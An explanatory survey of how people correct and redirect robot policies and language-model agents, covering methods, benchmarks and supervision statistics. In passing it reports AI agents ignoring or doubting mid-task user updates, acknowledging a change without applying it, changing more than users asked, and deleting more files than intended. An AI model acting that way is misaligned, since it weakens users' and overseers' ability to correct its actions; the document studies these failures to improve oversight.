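Chen, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Words Go a Long Way*, use neither rewards nor demonstrations. Their system, ARCHITECT, has a language model write a program that controls a robot arm through ready-made tools for seeing, grasping and moving. When the program fails, a person says what went wrong, for example that the robot should grasp a cup from the top. The language model compares the correction with a record of what each part of the program did, rewrites the program and stores the lesson as a short rule or piece of code, called a skill. It reads all the stored skills before writing the next program.

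In the main test, an expert corrected the robot during up to five practice runs on each of eight tasks. The final program then ran ten times without help. It succeeded 81 per cent of the time on average across the tasks, compared with 38 per cent when another AI model wrote the corrections from camera images. Human corrections helped most where the images were misleading. For example, if the depth sensor was wrong and the arm released an object too high, a person could see the gap at once.

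π0.5, a model trained on large amounts of robot data to turn images and instructions directly into movements, averaged 36 per cent. It was still better at two of the simplest tasks, putting a banana on a plate and a block in a basket. The comparison favours ARCHITECT somewhat, because π0.5 received no corrections. But a user cannot correct π0.5 in a sentence and expect the lesson to last, which is the limitation Chen and colleagues set out to remove.

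Six other people tested whether the skills carry over to a new task. Each taught the robot to place a cup upright on a table, then had it place a box upright on a shelf. On the second task, the robot needed an average of 0.83 corrections per trial when it had the skills from the first task and 4.67 when it didn't. When nobody could correct it, the robot completed the second task for four of the six people if it had the skills and for none if it didn't. The two failures with the skills came from people who had given only one correction on the first task. If a grasp succeeds by luck, nobody corrects it, so the library has no skill to help when the same grasp fails later.

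With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain. But the study shows that untrained phrasing can be enough, since people said things like "grasp the cup a little bit more to the left". The robot's behaviour changed because the program and the library changed, not the language model's parameters, so people can read and delete what the robot has learned.

An earlier system, Yell at Your Robot (2024), used spoken corrections to train the policy itself. Its high-level policy chooses short commands in ordinary language, and its low-level policy carries them out. When a person says "move a bit to the left", those words replace the high-level policy's command, so the robot responds at once. The software saves the correction with what the robot saw, and later trains the high-level policy to issue the same command in similar situations. Chen and colleagues point out that building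 the initial policy required special data collection and training. A correction works only if the low-level policy can carry it out.

### Training on a written correction

When the agent is a language model, a written correction can change its policy without first being converted into a list of features or commands. The policy gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Each token is an action, and a long answer contains thousands. If a user rates the whole answer −1, the simplest algorithms make all of its tokens less probable, including the good ones.

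Suppose a user asks an agent to clear out a folder, and the agent writes "delete all files". The user replies, "I only wanted the old ones gone." In a method called self-distillation, the software adds this reply to the model's input and has the same model recalculate the probability of each token it wrote. The training signal for a token is the difference:

A_t = ln π(y_t | x, c, y_<t) − ln π(y_t | x, y_<t)

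Here x is the request, c is the correction, y_t is the token at position t and y_<t is everything the agent wrote before it. If "all" had a probability of 0.6 without the correction and 0.03 with it, its signal is −3.0. If "delete" had a probability of 0.9 both times, its signal is zero. The update makes "all" less probable and leaves "delete" alone.

A fuller version compares the probabilities of every possible token at each position, with and without the correction. If the correction raises the probability of "old" from 0.1 to 0.8, training makes "old" more likely even though the agent never wrote it. Stopping the agent at the junction could only lower the value of going forward, whereas this signal also makes the better alternative more likely, which is like raising the value of turning right. The model learns to produce these probabilities without the correction in its input, so the user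 should not have to repeat it.

*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses this approach for feedback such as error messages from a model's programs. OpenClaw-RL (2026) applies a similar idea to agents in everyday use. It uses the user's next message to score the agent's last action and extract a written hint about what the agent should have done. The hint provides the token-level signal. Training runs in the background while the agent answers requests.

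The model being corrected also interprets the correction, so it trains on any misinterpretation. For example, "old" in a correction could mean older than a week or older than a year. A remark about one folder could also change how the agent treats every folder, because the update changes parameters it uses for all its answers.

### During learning or between rounds

The methods differ in when a person's words produce a lasting change, and in what can reverse it.

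| Method | What stores the advice | When it changes | What can reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maclin and Shavlik | The network that computes Q-values | During learning | Later rewards |
| Krening | A list of states and instructions | During learning | A new instruction |
| Watkins and colleagues | A policy that copies coached runs | After the coached runs | Further training |
| FLEX | The features in the reward | Between runs | Later corrections |
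| ARCHITECT | The program and skill library | Between runs | Edits to the library |
| Yell at Your Robot | The high-level policy | Between rounds of training | Further training |
| OpenClaw-RL | The language model's parameters | During use, in the background | Later feedback |

The delay matters most when the robot is already close to the drop. ARCHITECT asks for a correction after a failure or at the end of a run, and FLEX plans a new path after each correction. Neither is designed to act on a warning mid-movement, so a worker who sees the robot heading over the edge still needs a stop button. Krening's agent and Yell at Your Robot respond while the machine is moving.

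## Redirecting a trained policy that no longer learns

Developers usually stop updating a policy before they give it to its users. The policy is then frozen, meaning its parameters stay the same whatever its users do. Users can still change how it behaves by giving it a different instruction, choosing among the actions it proposes, or adding a correction to an action before it reaches the motors.

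Suppose the delivery robot's policy is frozen with its old preferences, under which it turns right at the junction 1.3 per cent of the time. A worker may manage to send it right today, but tomorrow the probability will again be 1.3 per cent if nobody intervenes. A lasting change has to come from outside the policy, for example from a correction that the software applies on every trip.

### Changing the instruction

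Many recent robot policies, including π0.5, are vision-language-action policies, which choose actions based on camera images and a written instruction. Such a policy has the form π(a | s, l), where l is the instruction, so the obvious way to redirect the robot is to replace l while the robot is working.

In *ReSteer*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) measured how often a simulated robot arm completed a new task when they switched its instruction partway through another. The arm started on one of ten tasks in the same scene. They tested three policies that each succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on single tasks. After a switch, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded 25 per cent of the time, MolmoACT 30 per cent and π0.5 40 per cent. Late switches failed more often than early ones.

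The researchers blame the training data. People usually demonstrate one task from start to finish under one instruction. If every demonstration in which the arm holds a bowl above the shelf ends with the bowl on the shelf, the policy can predict the next movement from the image alone, so it learns to ignore the instruction.

To find the states where this happens, they use conditional mutual information:

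I(A; L | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | s, L)

H is entropy, here the uncertainty about the robot's next action. The first term is the uncertainty when the instruction is unknown, and the second is the uncertainty that remains when it is known. Suppose the instruction is equally likely to be "shelf" or "sink". If the robot always moves left for "shelf" and right for "sink", knowing the instruction reduces the uncertainty from 1 bit to 0, so the measure is 1 bit. If it moves left 90 per cent of the time under either instruction, both terms are 0.47 bits and the measure is zero.

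A high value of this measure does not guarantee success, because a robot can respond to an instruction and still fail to carry it out. But across the models and training sets compared, the measure had a correlation of 0.74 with success after a switch, and computing it takes much less work than doing thousands of test runs.

They retrain the policy to switch between tasks. Software takes a moment from one task, finds a demonstration of another task at a similar stage, and joins the two with a short straight movement. The policy trains first on these switches and then on its own successful switches. In simulation, this raised the success rate after a switch by about ten percentage points.

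On a real robot in a toy kitchen, the original π0.5 followed 7 per cent of switches. Training on demonstrations of the separate tasks raised this to 33 per cent, and adding the artificial switches raised it to 73 per cent. The paper's figures for five individual switches average 24, 40 and 84 per cent for the same three policies, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the ranking is the same. The policy trained only on separate tasks completed them 90 per cent of the time, so a robot can perform its tasks well and still be hard to redirect.

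### Choosing among the policy's own actions

A policy that samples its actions can generate several options, and a person's input can determine which one the robot follows. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested this and related methods on frozen policies in *Inference-Time Policy Steering through Human Interactions* (inference time is when a trained model is in use). A user clicks on an object in the camera image, sketches a path or pushes the robot's arm. In the simplest method for clicks and sketches, post-hoc ranking, the policy generates a batch of possible paths and the robot follows the one closest to the user's input.

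Ranking can only select from actions the policy already proposes. *Towards Deploying VLA without Fine-Tuning* (2025) explicitly assumes that the policy can generate workable actions but has trouble selecting them. If the frozen delivery robot turns right 1.3 per cent of the time, five samples have about a 6 per cent chance of including a right turn, and 32 samples have about a 35 per cent chance. Taking more samples won't help if the robot never turns right.

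A program can also choose among the policy's proposals. In *Visual Verification Enables Inference-time Steering and Autonomous Policy Improvement* (2026), the policy proposes five short sequences of actions at each control step, and an automatic check compares them with a planned path. The robot runs at 15 steps a second, too fast for a person to compare the proposals. A click or a sketch avoids this problem because the person indicates the goal once and the software applies it to every batch of proposals.

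Wang and colleagues' more powerful methods influence the paths while the policy is generating them. They use a diffusion policy, which starts with random noise and refines it into a path over many steps. One method, guided diffusion, pulls the path towards the user's input at each step. The result roughly follows the sum of two distributions, one for what the policy would do and one for what the user asked for. The best method, stochastic sampling, takes extra refinement steps so that the result follows their product instead.

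Averaging and multiplying give different results when a user sketches a path through a wall. Suppose the policy gives the left route a probability of 0.6, the right route 0.4 and the wall 0, while the sketch gives them weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Averaging the two gives the wall a probability of 0.3. Multiplying them and rescaling gives the wall 0, the left route one third and the right route two thirds. The robot then takes the right route, which fits the sketch better than the left.

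In a physical toy kitchen, users tried to switch a robot arm from the skill it had started to another. The table shows how often the arm attempted what the user wanted, how often it completed any valid action, and how often it did both.

| User's input | Attempted the intended skill (%) | Succeeded at some skill (%) | Succeeded at the intended skill (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38 | 90 | 34 |
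| Click, with guided diffusion | 37 | 82 | 32 |
| Click, with stochastic sampling | 71 | 73 | 55 |
| Push on the arm | 89 | 37 | 30 |

Pushing the arm was the most reliable way to change what the robot attempted, but it often left the arm in a position the policy had not learned to handle. Overall, pushing was slightly less successful than leaving the robot alone. Clicking with stochastic sampling gave the best result, although the robot still failed to do what the user wanted almost half the time.

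A block-stacking test showed the same trade-off. With ranking, the robot never dropped or misplaced a block, but it chose the intended one only 33 per cent of the time. Strong guidance raised this to 86 per cent but cut successful handling to 15 per cent. When the guidance was switched off halfway through the refinement, the robot chose the intended block 83 per cent of the time and handled blocks successfully 84 per cent of the time, because the early steps settle which block the arm heads for and the later ones restore a movement the policy has learned. Wang and colleagues did not run a user study, and the repeated sampling makes their best method slow.

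### Adding a correction to the actions

Two newer methods let a person supply part of an action and leave the rest to the policy. *Steering Autoregressive Vision-Language-Action Policies via Action Token Intervention* (2026) covers policies that generate a movement as a series of tokens. Its method inserts tokens derived from the user's input, and the policy completes the series. *RoboPrompt* (2026) turns occasional human input into a rough draft of the movement, which the policy refines. A setting controls how far the policy may depart from the draft.

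In *What Can One Sentence Fix?*, Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) add a correction directly to the policy's output, which can produce movements the policy would never have generated on its own. To find out which failures such a correction could repair, they first ran OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 simulated tasks that neither had trained on, and one person sorted the instructions that led to failures into four types.

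| Type of failure | Example | OpenVLA-OFT (%) | π0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task misunderstanding | Takes the wrong bowl when told to take "the middle bowl" | 47 | 50 |
| Perception failure | Takes a can when told to take the milk | 25 | 22 |
| Execution misalignment | Reaches the right object but grasps too high | 23 | 22 |
| Multi-step planning | Completes the first step and abandons the second | 5 | 7 |

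Execution misalignment is the only kind of misalignment in which the robot has the right target and the right plan. It moves too far or not far enough, or pushes too weakly, and a small added movement might fix that. But the robot cannot infer from an added movement which bowl the person meant.

To correct this kind of failure, a person watches a failed attempt and writes a sentence such as "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model, GPT-5 mini, converts it into a direction (down), a size ("more") and a time window (from 1 to 2 seconds into the attempt). The software then adds a bias δ to the policy's action:

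a_corrected = a + δ, with δ = w × φ(t)

The weight w depends on the size of the correction. "Slightly" means 30 to 50 per cent of the largest step the controller allows, "more" 50 to 80 per cent, and "much" 80 to 100 per cent. The function φ rises from 0 at the start of the window to 1 and returns to 0 at the end, so the correction fades in and out, after which the policy alone controls the arm. If w is 0.6 downwards and the policy's own command is 0.2 downwards when φ reaches 1, the arm moves down at 0.8 of its largest step.

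A sentence can contain several corrections, although most tasks needed only one or two. The first sentence worked for most tasks. For the rest, the researchers watched another attempt and revised the sentence. The software then reuses the correction on later attempts at the same task.

On the 40 simulated tasks the policy had trained on, it failed 139 of 2,000 attempts. Retrying the failures with corrections recovered 65 of them, which raised the success rate from 93.1 to 96.3 per cent. On the 90 new tasks, corrections recovered 33 of 328 failures, and the success rate rose from 27.1 to 34.4 per cent. The recovery rate on the new tasks was low mainly because only 64 of the 328 failures were execution misalignment, and the rest were of the other three types. Corrections recovered about half of those 64.

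Corrections worked best when the robot failed in the same way every time. When it was putting a black bowl in the top drawer, half a second of extra downward movement recovered nine out of ten failures. Closing the top drawer had the lowest recovery rate because each attempt failed in a different way.

A reused correction can also spoil attempts that would have succeeded. Kwon and colleagues express the change in the success rate as:

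gain = p × ρ − (1 − p) × β

p is the share of attempts that fail without the correction, ρ is the share of those failures that the correction recovers, and β is the share of successful attempts that it breaks. In one task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Without the correction, it failed 9 of 50 attempts. Applying the correction to all 50 recovered 5 failures but broke 8 of the 41 successes, a net loss of three successes. The main simulation results don't include broken successes because the researchers retried only the failures.

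They also did not test retries without corrections, so luck may explain some of the recoveries. As a partial check, GPT-5 mini watched the same failures and wrote corrections in the same format, and none of them worked in up to ten attempts. If retries often succeeded by luck alone, some of these should have succeeded, unless the bad corrections prevented it.

The real-robot test avoids the problem of selective retries because the correction applied to every attempt. The researchers moved the base of a robot arm, which made it miss objects it had previously grasped. They then wrote a correction for each failing run of ten attempts, taking 40 to 80 seconds to write each one. In two conditions with a familiar object, success rose from 10 of 30 attempts to 30 of 30. With a new object, it rose from 2 of 30 to 24 of 30. Two long tasks, folding a shirt and stacking boxes, stayed at 0 of 30 even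 with corrections, because the robot never got past the first step.

This is strong evidence that a short correction can compensate for a consistent error, but weaker evidence that ordinary users could write one. The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, knew the format, and had set the meaning of words like "slightly" through trials in simulation. The comparison with GPT-5 mini doesn't settle whether a person is necessary, because it used a small model from 2025. Kwon and colleagues doubt that a stronger model would be enough by itself. They cite tests in which GPT-6 Astra misjudged heights, angles and timing when it controlled robots directly, but correcting a policy after watching it fail is a different task.

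The policy learns nothing from the correction. The software replays it unchanged, and the person has to give a new sentence if the task changes or the base moves again. If someone deletes the correction, the robot goes back to missing the object. Making the correction a lasting part of the policy would take further training, for example on recordings of the corrected attempts, much as takeovers supply training data.

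### Interrupting a language-model agent

A language model in everyday use is normally frozen too. The probability of each possible next token depends on the model's parameters and its context, which is the text it is given as input, including the user's messages and the results of its earlier actions. A new message changes the context and therefore the probabilities, as the user's correction did for the agent clearing out a folder. Unless developers train the model on that message, its effect lasts only while it remains in the context.

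A user can halt such an agent or redirect it. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, pressing Escape interrupts the model mid-response so that the user can type again, according to Anthropic's help page. Pressing it twice opens a menu for returning to an earlier point in the session. Users can redirect GitHub's agent without halting it, according to GitHub's *steering and queueing* documentation. In the documentation's example, a user requests a session-based login system and, while the agent is working, asks for tokens instead. The software inserts the message into the current turn, the stretch of work between one user request and the agent's final reply.

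The software around the model, called a harness, determines when the model receives a user's message. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026) lists three options for a message that arrives during a turn: hold it until the next turn, add it before the agent's next step, or refuse it if the turn is about to end. If a user types "only the old ones" while an agent is deleting files, a harness that holds the message may deliver it after the last file is gone. Even a message added before the next step cannot cancel a command the agent has already sent.

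### How often people step in

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed how people supervise Claude Code. Users with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted 5 per cent of turns, and more experienced users about 9 per cent. But experienced users also let the agent act without asking for approval in over 40 per cent of sessions, compared with about 20 per cent for newer users. Anthropic's explanation is that new users approve each action in advance and so have less reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

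Users interrupted most often to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32 per cent of interruptions. In another 17 per cent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 5 per cent the user had changed the requirements. Claude itself sorted the interruptions into these groups, so the shares are approximate.

Most corrections come after the agent has finished its turn. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions that software developers agreed to share. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted 4.5 per cent of turns but objected to the result of 45.7 per cent, for example by correcting it or reporting that it did not work. Half of the turns lasted less than about 20 seconds, which left little time to interrupt.

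The agent can also stop to ask a question. In Baumann and colleagues' *SWE-chat* data, Claude Code did this on about 3 per cent of turns, less often than users interrupted it. In its own, much larger sample, Anthropic found that Claude Code stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. The developers in *SWE-chat* chose to publish their sessions, so they may not be typical.

A person who interrupts an agent does not always tell it what to do instead. *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), which builds simulated users from recorded sessions, uses the label "interrupted" when a user stops the agent before it finishes and "redirected" when a user changes the approach because of what the agent did. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, the most common reasons for intervening called for redirection. Sixty-five per cent said they had stepped in because the agent had misunderstood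 the task or was heading in the wrong direction, 54 per cent because its approach was wrong or too complicated, and 51 per cent because it had changed more than they asked.

These users type their corrections in ordinary language, but most of them are programmers who can read the agent's work. Someone who can't read code may not notice a wrong approach until the finished program fails.

### How well models take a change of plan

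A message can reach the model in time and still have little effect. In *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2025) tested models that write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. They gave a model a mathematics or programming problem altered to be wrong or incomplete, then supplied the missing information partway through its work. Accuracy fell by up to 60 per cent when the update came late.

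About 80 per cent of the errors after an update came from what the researchers call self-doubt. In one problem, a jury awards scores from 0 to y, and the update changes the range to 1 to y. The model notes the correction, rereads the original problem, questions whether the update is right and returns to its old reasoning. The researchers added a sentence, written as if by the model, stating that the update really came from the user. This fixed the self-doubt on two sets of easier mathematics problems but helped only partly on harder mathematics and on programming.

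Interruptions had side effects too. When Wu and colleagues cut the reasoning short and demanded an answer, some models kept reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times longer than usual. When they asked the models to hurry, some stopped reasoning almost immediately, and accuracy on hard problems fell by up to 30 per cent.

Updating a model with the extra sentence still usually took fewer tokens in total than starting again. The main tests used open-weight models from 2025, some of them small, because commercial services do not let outsiders insert text into a model's reasoning. These results are a poor guide to how often the strongest current models fail.

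An agent that acts on the world has to correct what it has already done as well as its reasoning. In *When Users Change Their Mind*, Zou, Miao and colleagues (2026) gave web-browsing agents 165 tasks and changed each request about 60 per cent of the way through. In one task, agents were comparing walking and driving times on a map when the user added that the trip should start at Randyland. One agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so its answer described the wrong trip. Another changed the form and recalculated the route.

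When the update added a requirement, the best model, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 55 per cent of the tasks within 30 further actions. Three open-weight models completed between 23 and 30 per cent. When the update corrected a mistake in the request, most models almost never succeeded without the correction, so their successes with it show that they used the new information. Zou and colleagues compared the agents with ones that never received the update, but not with ones that had the full request from the beginning, so their results do not show how much of the failure comes from the interruption rather than the difficulty of the tasks. All the models date from 2025.

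Developers can train a model to handle such changes. *Apodex 1.1* (2026) describes a research agent whose training included constructed examples of users correcting facts, changing priorities, adding files and cancelling work. These examples were meant to teach the agent to work out which parts of its plan a message affects and keep the rest. As with the robot policies in *ReSteer*, the agent's ability to follow a new instruction partway through a task depends on training done before the policy was frozen.

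### Why people rarely step in during large-scale training

When developers train a language model by large-scale reinforcement learning, a person seldom watches each step. Software typically runs many attempts at many tasks at once. An automatic check, such as a set of tests for a program, scores each finished attempt, and the algorithm updates the model's parameters from the whole batch.

Suppose each update to the model uses a batch of 500 tasks, with 16 attempts per task and 50 steps per attempt. At five seconds per step, one person would need about 556 hours to look at all 400,000 steps in a batch.

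Redirecting only a few attempts would avoid most of this labour but could distort what the model learns. Many algorithms evaluate an attempt by comparing its score with those of other attempts at the same task. If a person helps with one of the 16, it may score higher because of the help, and the algorithm will reinforce everything the model did in that attempt, including its mistakes. The person's own words also cause the same problem for on-policy learning as takeovers do, because the current policy did not choose them. The designer would have to mark them and leave them out of the update.

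People therefore tend to intervene between batches or runs, by changing the tasks, the scoring or the training method. They mostly do this in code, but an AI agent that manages the training can take the instruction in words. *What is Missing from AI Post-Training AI* (2026) studied agents that train other models and found that they tend to commit to one strategy early. The researchers copied a run at its midpoint and told the agent which new strategy to switch to. On all three benchmarks, the redirected run finished with a higher score than the original, by up to 17 points. The researchers picked these midpoints from runs that had already finished, which a live supervisor could not do. When they told the agent only to reconsider its strategy, without naming another, it kept the old one every time.
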